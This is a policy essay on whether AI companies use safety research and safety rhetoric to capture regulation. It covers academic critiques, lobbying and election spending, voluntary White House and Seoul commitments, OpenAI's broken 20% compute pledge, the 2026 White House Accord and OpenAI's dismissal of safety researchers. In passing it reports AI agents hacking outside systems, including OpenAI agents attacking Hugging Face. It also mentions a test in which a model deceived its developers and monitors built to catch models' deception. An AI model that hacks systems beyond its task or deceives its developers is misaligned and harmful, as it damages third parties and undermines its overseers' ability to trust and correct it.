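The study probably underrepresents Anthropic, the company most often accused of using safety to win influence. The team kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained at least one of 17 terms, including "OpenAI", "Google", "Meta" and "regulat". Neither "Anthropic" nor "safety" was on the list, so an article about Anthropic's safety research could be included only if its title contained another of the terms. The study's coverage also ends before Congress debated the ban on state AI laws and before California passed SB 53.

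A broader problem is that many of the 249 instances wouldn't count as capture by a stricter definition. A company that breaks a privacy law, for example, hasn't steered the law toward its own interest. The team calls its work descriptive and says it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The study does show that when companies and their allies argued about regulation in this period, they mostly said there was too much of it.

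### Whether safety research keeps rules voluntary

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the most direct argument that safety research itself weakens regulation. They build on the work of the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that a company can change the effect of a law by changing its technology as well as by lobbying. Wu described how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote software that made copyright law hard to apply. Yew and Judge apply his idea to AI evaluations, alignment techniques and the open release of models, all of which they think can direct officials toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

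Their argument about evaluations has four steps:

1. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, and build voluntary safety frameworks on them.
2. The same companies say that the science of evaluation is too young to support detailed laws.
3. Governments and universities respond by helping to develop the science, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible.
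4. Binding rules therefore arrive later, or are weaker, than they would have been.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. Anthropic's scaling policy described evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about a model's skills. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called the field's youth "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had told the government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". These statements are a little awkward together, but they don't contradict each other, because a test can be good enough for a company to act on and still be too unreliable for a court to use as grounds for a fine.

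The third step is partly right. Governments set up testing institutes that work closely with companies, and a research fund financed in part by Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI has paid outside researchers to study evaluations. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly interprets the first American testing agreements as a sign that the government had agreed to let industry expertise lead.

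The fourth step is the weakest, because California, New York and the EU all used voluntary frameworks as a model for binding or semi-binding rules. If the frameworks were a substitute for law, we would expect them to have prevented such rules. Amodei's 2026 call for mandatory testing also fits his 2024 explanation that uncertainty was the reason to wait. A company using uncertainty as an excuse would probably have cited new uncertainties to justify further delay.

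Yew and Judge could fairly reply that the frameworks influenced what the laws contained. The duties that survived in California and New York were mostly ones that companies had already accepted. Without company frameworks to copy, legislators might have passed something stricter, or they might have passed nothing, and there is no way to know which.

Yew and Judge make a separate argument about alignment techniques that use one AI model to supervise another. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, which reduces the need for people to do it. Yew and Judge worry that this makes safety look automatic, which hides the human labor behind the models and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. They report that the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows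 its rules.

The archive unit seriously overstated this, since no alignment technique ensures anything of the kind. But an archive describing the technology is very different from a legislature weakening a law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also place their duties on the developer, no matter how much of its safety work it has automated. The better-documented change in Yew and Judge concerns open-source software and had nothing to do with alignment research. Google asked for the AI Act to exclude such software because of its importance to innovation, and the final Act exempted many open-source systems.

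Yew and Judge say they aren't claiming that the techniques fail to protect people. Their argument would apply to excellent alignment research as much as to poor work, so it is useful as a warning to officials but of little help in deciding which companies to trust.

### Whether safety rules are especially easy to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf focuses on regulation rather than safety research, and argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Citing Metcalf, Dickinson writes that high-technology industries are particularly vulnerable because innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

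The argument is that industries with the three features are prone to capture and AI has all three, so AI safety rules are prone to capture. The second premise is close to obvious.

The three features in the first premise don't all have the same effect. A regulator that depends on companies for information is easier to mislead. Fast innovation is less clearly bad, since a rule written to protect today's leaders may be useless to them once the technology changes. Concentration helps companies act together if they want the same thing, but AI companies have taken opposite sides on several bills.

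The argument also does not establish its suggestion that safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. The same features would help AI companies capture rules on copyright, privacy or energy, or prevent rules altogether. The argument needs a further premise about safety, such as that safety claims are unusually hard for outsiders to check, or that fear makes people accept rules they would otherwise question. Both are plausible, and the first fits the lack of any agreed measure of alignment.

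The R Street Institute offers another possible explanation, the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly benefited because the bans removed their legal competition. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. AI is unusual in that the Baptists and the bootleggers may work for the same company. On this theory, alignment researchers can be entirely sincere and still help a company get a rule it wants for other reasons.

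The most familiar way for a company to profit from regulation is through compliance costs that weigh more heavily on its smaller competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that many of these costs are fixed, so large companies can absorb them more easily, and lists safety standards among the barriers that AI companies might lobby for. For example, a hypothetical $5 million safety report would cost 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also expresses skepticism about a central AI regulator, notes that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new ones.

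Metcalf's concern, even if correct, isn't enough reason for governments to delay safety rules. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group that gains political influence as its market grows. If so, a government that delays rules for fear of capture will face a stronger industry when it eventually writes them. The better response is probably to design rules that are hard to capture, for example by exempting small developers and paying for expertise that doesn't depend on the companies.

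### From Sacks's accusation to the antitrust exemption

The academic worry became a political dispute in October 2025. After Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of increasingly capable AI, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

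Amodei answered in a public statement a week later. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense. He also said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

Amodei had the better argument on start-ups, since it's hard to see how a law can keep out companies it exempts. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role in state legislation, since legislators in many states were writing their own AI bills. But a law that exempts start-ups can still burden Anthropic's large competitors, and Amodei's answer doesn't rule that out.

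Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. In 2024, Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some public discussion of capture, particularly when the accusers were companies or investors who would gain from fewer rules. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the government, but his interests don't make him wrong, and neither do Anthropic's interests make its safety research wrong.

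The dispute grew in mid-September 2026, when Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan to regulate the industry. He wrote that a race driven by commercial incentives could make the risks worse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

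Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, which gave it an obvious interest in slowing everyone down.

Whether a slowdown would favor the leading company depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If everyone stops for a year, the leader keeps its six-month lead and gets an extra year to sell the best product. If the rule limits how capable any model can be, competitors can catch up while the leader waits. A company that wanted to protect its position would prefer the first design, so the details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motives than a general call to slow down.

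A coordinated slowdown could also violate American antitrust law, which generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more for less. AI companies asked for an exemption so that they could cooperate on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request "a ruse" but accepts that companies might hold safety talks under a suitable structure. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Patriot Post, makes much the same complaint and accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel".

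The critics are right to be suspicious, but an antitrust exemption could cover two different activities. The first is sharing safety information, such as a new way of getting around safeguards or a test in which a model deceived its developers. This needn't restrict competition, and companies can already ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. The second is agreeing on when to release models. Outsiders would struggle to tell a real safety pause from a cartel, since both would mean fewer new models.

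An exemption limited to safety findings, with government officials present and a public record of what was discussed, would be hard to abuse, but one that let companies agree among themselves on the pace of development would be close to what the critics describe. There is a real safety case for the wider exemption, because a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. But that argument supports having a government set the pace much more than it supports letting companies do so in private.

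### Critics on the left and the right

The essay brought together people who agree on little else. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the solution. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, says much the same of Anthropic's leaked federal bill. Merchant acknowledges that the bill could be read generously, as the work of people who have genuine fears about their technology and want the government to be able to step in, but dismisses it as a bad joke.

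On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is too kind a word, because big business is "the father of the regulations" and doesn't need to capture them. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford a more competitive industry unless its revenue keeps growing extraordinarily fast. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, reports the conservative commentator's claim that AI companies want to "keep anybody else out for decades to come" and to engage in censorship.

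Carney's description of big business as the father of regulation fits Anthropic's draft bill, which the company wrote itself. It fits the state laws less well, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill.

Another conservative column, The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), gives the best historical example. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. It could do so much damage because nobody could start a major airline without its permission. No American AI law gives an agency that power over new companies. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 might have had it, so the comparison is a good argument against licensing but a poor one against transparency laws.

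Left and right both distrust the companies, but that is weak evidence that capture has happened. Noah wants regulation that the public controls, while several conservative critics seem to want less regulation. They would probably disagree about almost any specific bill, including whether it resulted from capture.

### How good the replies are

During the first international AI summit in 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that even companies challenging the leading AI companies were asking the government to intervene.

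The exemptions for small developers are the strongest reply to the charge that safety laws protect large companies from start-ups, but they are a weaker reply to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden Meta or xAI. They could also become less useful if a fast-growing start-up crosses a revenue threshold before it has a safety team, though a company with $500 million in revenue can presumably hire one.

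The second reply is that other large companies have opposed binding rules. If safety laws mainly protected established companies, those companies should have welcomed them. But AI Now Institute notes that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, even though it covered only a narrow class of advanced models. This is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants strict safety rules. It is weak evidence about Anthropic, which might benefit from rules that its competitors dislike. It is also consistent with the other kind of capture, in which companies try to keep rules weak.

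The last reply is that advocates have been harmed by their position. Anthropic kept supporting state regulation after the president's AI adviser attacked it, and Amodei later blamed that support for some of the company's trouble with the Pentagon. A company that cared only about profit might have dropped its support. But the harm is hard to separate from that of refusing the Pentagon's terms, which had nothing to do with regulating competitors. A company might also accept losses now in the hope of gaining much more from favorable rules later, and investors often tolerate such losses.

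Together, the replies are a good answer to Sacks's charge that safety rules are a plot against start-ups, but a much weaker answer to the milder charge that Anthropic sincerely wants safety rules and also prefers the ones that suit it.

### Money on each side

Company spending is a useful check on what companies say, because praising regulation is easier than spending money to support it. However, the figures are incomplete. In 2023, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120%, and industry organizations employed 85% of them, according to data cited by Wei and colleagues. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

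American lobbying reports must list a company's total spending and the bills it discussed, but not which side it took, so they don't distinguish money Anthropic spent supporting a bill from money Meta spent opposing it. Election spending is somewhat easier to sort because political committees usually announce what they want.

| Money | Amount | Position on AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Musk to groups supporting Trump, 2024 | $250 million | Unclear, since Musk had backed SB 1047 |
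| Leading the Future, a political committee started in 2025 | More than $100 million raised by early 2026, by its own account | For light, industry-friendly rules |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, February 2026 | $20 million | For AI safeguards |

Birhane and colleagues report Musk's donations and list the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the committee's founders. Musk gave the largest sum in the table, but his donations are the least informative because he had many reasons to want Trump elected.

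Going by the other two figures, the committee favoring lighter rules had at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave to the other side. Both figures predate most of the 2026 midterm campaign, and other donors have also funded candidates who favor regulation, so the final ratio may have been quite different. Still, the figures support the interviewees' view that most industry pressure was toward weaker rules.

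By 2026 Anthropic had published safety research for years and had plenty of access to Congress. Its $20 million donation also suggests that it did not think these were enough to get the laws it wanted, since it could otherwise have kept the money or spent it on more research.

### Which parts of capture have been shown

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's standard for regulatory capture requires evidence that industry deliberately moved a rule away from the public interest. The table shows how the clearest cases measure up to that standard and whether safety research played any visible part in them.

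| Change | Did companies seek it? | Did officials make it? | Did the public lose protection? | Part played by safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for open-source systems in the EU AI Act | Yes, Google | Yes | Disputed | None visible |
| Weaker treatment of discrimination in the draft EU code | Yes, Google and Microsoft | Yes, then partly reversed | Partly | None visible |
| Narrower penalties in SB 1047 | Yes, Anthropic | Yes, but the governor vetoed the bill | Possibly | Anthropic cited the youth of the science |
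| Removal of outside audits from SB 53 | Industry had resisted them in earlier bills | Yes | Probably | None visible |
| Antitrust exemption for AI companies | Yes | Still a proposal in October 2026 | Depends on its scope | Safety is the main argument for it |

Companies clearly tried to change rules, and in several cases officials made the changes the companies had asked for. The evidence that the requests caused the changes is fairly good for SB 1047, whose author credited Anthropic, and more circumstantial elsewhere. Harm to the public is the hardest part to establish. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, their interviewees gave 14 different goals, so experts may disagree about whether a rule shows capture or a sensible compromise.

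The removal of audits from SB 53 comes closest to meeting the whole standard. An outside audit would have given the public a check that it now lacks, and companies had an obvious motive to avoid one. But the available evidence doesn't include a document or witness connecting a particular company's request to the deletion.

Safety research is hardly visible in most of these cases. Companies that wanted weaker rules usually talked about innovation or legal uncertainty, and neither argument depends on safety research. The antitrust exemption would be the best test of whether safety research can be a tool of capture, because the argument for it rests almost entirely on safety. If Congress grants an exemption that covers release dates as well as safety findings, and the companies that asked for it then delay cheaper products while charging more for existing ones, critics will have most of the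 evidence of capture that Carpenter and Moss require.

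## Whether goodwill pays for research, judged by pledges, budgets and staff

A company could win officials' trust, get rules it likes and still spend none of the benefit on alignment research. Comparing its alignment budget before and after it won that trust would test this, but none of the leading AI companies is known to publish one regularly. The remaining evidence is weaker, such as audits of company promises, reports of who has left the safety teams, and statements to investors.

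### Promises to the Biden White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included having people try to make the companies' models misbehave (red-teaming), protecting the files that contain the models, and advancing AI safety research. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

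The government never set up a way to check whether companies kept their commitments, so academics checked instead. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

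OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 23% in the paper's table of scores but 17% in its summary.

The scores measure openness as much as conduct. A company that guarded its models well but didn't disclose this got no credit. Companies whose models don't produce images or sound got full marks for labeling such content.

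For alignment, the most relevant indicator is whether a company advanced AI safety research. Twelve of the 16 did, including Apple, which earned only four points overall. OpenAI got the point for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous models and not really research. Nvidia got it for a toolkit that helps developers build safer chatbots. Wang and colleagues admit that the promise was very vague and that they gave credit for minimal steps. That was probably fair, but it means a company with one useful tool scores the same as a company with a hundred alignment researchers.

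The audit also can't easily show whether access makes companies keep their promises, because it counts some access as a kept promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and they got it for signing testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies also earned two points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else, and those two points account for about 7 percentage points of the gap. The rest may just reflect that the biggest developers do more safety work and write more about it.

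A more serious limitation is that the audit has no baseline. A company that had been red-teaming its models for years got the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report what they changed because of such commitments, which would help a lot.

### Google and the Seoul commitments

AI companies promised frontier safety frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. They also promised to be open about how they applied the frameworks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in assessing risks.

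On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card (Google's version of a system card). Google said this was because the release was experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. In August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks.

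The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, so the parliamentarians had a better case on the spirit of the commitments than on the wording. But Google's excuse that the model was experimental wasn't very good either. That label doesn't make what the model might do any less worrying, and a safety report is most useful before people start using the model.

The dispute was about reporting, so we can learn little from it about how much research Google did. It better shows what a company loses when politicians accuse it of breaking a safety promise. Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute that December and signed an American testing agreement five months later. There is no visible sign that the accusation reduced its access.

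### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI made the most specific promise about alignment research of any of these companies. On July 5, 2023, seven weeks after Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

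In December 2023 the team published experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

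It is hard to say exactly how badly OpenAI broke the promise, because the wording can be read in very different ways. If, to use invented numbers, OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 for 100 units of work a year, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, or 20 units spread over the four years, which is 5 a year. If the company's capacity then grew to 800 units a year by the end of the four years, the team's share would be 2.5% on the first reading and about 0.6% on the second. Most people who heard "20%" in 2023 probably thought it meant a fifth of OpenAI's computers.

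In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. Altman answered on X on August 1 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company. This changed the promise considerably, because company-wide safety work includes safeguards against misuse, which OpenAI needs to sell its products. In the same post, Altman said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. The institute announced the agreement four weeks later.

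So OpenAI got favorable attention for announcing the research, failed to deliver much of it, and still received one of the first two American testing agreements. This weakens the case for the last link of the chain, in which a company puts part of its political benefit into more research. If officials give credit for an announcement and don't withdraw it afterwards, a company has little political reason to pay for the research. The senators' letter shows that some officials remembered the promise, and their question may have pushed Altman to restate it. But the institute had its own reason to want access to OpenAI's models, regardless of how many chips the Superalignment team had received.

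### Who left, and what departures can show

The Decoder, citing Vox, reported that at least seven people working on the safety of very advanced AI left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Fortune reported in October 2024 that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, said their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

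Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained increasing influence over which research on the risks of advanced AI the company thought appropriate to publish. This claim matters more here than the numbers because, if true, it means political considerations were holding back safety research, or at least its publication, when the research-sustaining view predicts that they would encourage it. The claim is plausible but far from proved, since Kokotajlo was a critic who had left the company over such concerns and OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

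Since then, OpenAI has reorganized its safety work so often that it's difficult to count the people doing it. In July 2024 it moved the head of its preparedness team, which tests for dangerous abilities, to other research, and it later spread that team's work across several groups. In October 2024 it closed another team, which advised on readiness for advanced AI. The company still employs alignment researchers and publishes their work, but a count from 2024 is almost useless for estimating how many there are in late 2026.

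Departures are also a poor measure of investment. A team that loses 15 people and hires 25 has grown, but only the departures make the news. People sometimes leave companies with large safety programs too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who warned that "the world is in peril".

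In a rare disclosure of growth figures, Google DeepMind's main alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in 20 months. Google's American testing agreement came 21 months later. This is modest evidence that Google funded the growth for some reason other than access to American testers, though the company may have been hoping for that access, and a small team can double without costing Google much.

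### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is usually called the White House Accord, and it followed the summer's hacking incidents. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company made four commitments:

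- It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- It will give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- It will have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- It will have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

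Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The task force that oversees it, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force can still make companies nervous. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, handled the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, and in October the force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Since the export controls in June, the companies have also known that the administration can find legal powers to use against them if it wants to.

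The White House probably didn't invite the companies because of their alignment research. Nvidia, for example, mainly makes chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) points to political donations as another route to access, since Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. But Amodei was also invited, although Anthropic was fighting the administration in court, so the White House seems to have chosen the companies whose models and chips mattered most.

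The Accord fits the theory of voluntary restraint fairly well. According to The Straits Times, a September poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Congress was deadlocked, and Trump opposed federal legislation. A company in that position has good reason to offer something that makes a law look less urgent. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the agreement only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

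The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the task force agreed on several. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column of the table is an assessment of whether each one would require new research.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | Would it require new research? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No, existing staff could do it |
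| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Possibly, depending on what the roadmap promises |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Unlikely, since eight weeks is too short for new methods |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | No |

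Most of this is compliance work. It will create jobs for auditors, lawyers and people who write reports for boards, and some of them may be useful. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The promise to monitor alignment is the exception. There is no agreed measure of alignment, so a company that took this promise seriously would have to pay for years of research. The mention of alignment is also notable because CAISI's remit concentrated on hacking and weapons.

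But the audit commitment is easier to keep than it sounds, because the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company builds a monitor that it expects to catch half of a model's attempts to deceive it. If the monitor does catch half, it is operating as intended and the company passes. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The Accord would create lasting demand for alignment research if the auditors or the task force kept asking for better monitors than the companies had, and if failing had consequences. Neither condition is in the text, whereas the EU code and SB 53 at least carry penalties.

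### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days after the Accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

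The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both accounts. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

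OpenAI disputes this. In a statement on October 9, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the matter a "breach of trust". It said its work requires a high degree of trust, but it didn't say what information the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

Both accounts could be largely true. A company can have a sensible rule about confidential information, an employee can break it while honestly trying to help an investigation, and managers can enforce it more strictly because they dislike what the investigation found. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, but it knows much more than it has made public, so its silence on the details makes its account somewhat harder to accept. METR could perhaps clear up part of this by describing what it received and through whom.

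OpenAI had already dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over alleged leaks in 2024, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Two cases in three years don't establish a policy of removing critics, especially since employees do sometimes leak.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could weaken the work that the Accord is supposed to encourage. Outside evaluators learn a lot from talking with the people who built and tested a model. If those people worry that a careless sentence could get them fired, they will send every question to the legal department, and the evaluators will learn less. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could easily reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator.

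The case also suggests that hiring good researchers isn't enough. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the danger, and a larger budget for such people wouldn't have helped much unless executives listened to them.

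### What the companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose a lot about their finances, so Anthropic's stock market filing could show what it spends on safety. Basu and Duball both describe the filing, but neither reports a figure for alignment spending. Basu writes that the prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Duball quotes its warnings about unpredictable legal claims. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which also delays its prospectus.

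More filings may not solve the problem, because American accounting rules require a public company to disclose its total spending on research and development but not how much of it goes to alignment. A company can also describe its safety work at length without giving a number that anyone could check the following year.

A total for alignment spending would be useful but could mislead. A company might raise its alignment budget from $50 million to $100 million in a year when its whole research budget grows from $1 billion to $4 billion. It could truthfully announce that it had doubled its alignment spending, even though the share had fallen from 5% to 2.5% and the models its alignment team has to study had presumably become much more powerful. Alignment's share of computing power may therefore be the most informative figure, because alignment researchers compete for the same chips as the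 people building the next model.

### Other reasons to pay for alignment research

Even if a company published a larger alignment budget the year after it signed a testing agreement, the budget might have grown for at least four reasons other than goodwill.

| Reason to spend | When spending should rise | Why it is easy to confuse with goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory goodwill | When officials are writing rules or choosing whom to consult | |
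| Recruiting | When rivals are competing for researchers who care about safety | The best-known researchers also impress officials |
| Customer demand | When unreliable models cost the company sales | Incidents that upset customers also upset officials |
| Fear of lawsuits | When courts or victims begin to hold developers responsible | Lawsuits and new laws often follow the same incident |
| Conviction | When the company's leaders think their models are getting more dangerous | More dangerous models also attract officials' attention |

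Companies may well fund safety research to help them recruit. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to focus more on alignment. People like them can work almost anywhere, and a company without a serious alignment program would struggle to hire them.

Fear of lawsuits became a more plausible motive for safety research in 2026. Duball reports that OpenAI is facing a class action over the Hugging Face attack. A company that expects to defend itself in court would want evidence that it had looked for dangerous behavior, although it might also worry that plaintiffs would use its findings against it.

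These reasons are hard to separate because nearly all of them arose at once in the summer of 2026. After the hacking incidents, officials demanded explanations, victims went to court, and customers had cause to worry. An increase in alignment spending in late 2026 would be consistent with every row of the table.

Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 would have been a better test if the company had published its alignment spending every quarter, so that outsiders could look for a drop. Between February and April it lost the goodwill of much of the executive branch, while its models kept improving and its leaders' beliefs about the danger presumably stayed the same. Even this test would have been imperfect, because the company still had friends in Congress, in Britain and at the NSA, and it might have kept up its research to try to win the others back.

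Economists could estimate how much American corporate charity is politically motivated because corporate foundations have to list their grants in tax filings. There is no similar record for alignment research, so the politically motivated share could be 2% or 60% and the public evidence would look much the same.

A modest disclosure rule would help. Each large developer could report annually how much money, how many staff and what share of its computing power went to alignment research, and the auditors it has to hire under the Accord could check the figures. The rule would have to define alignment research and keep the definition fixed from year to year. Otherwise a company could meet an old promise by counting more kinds of work, as OpenAI did with its 20%.
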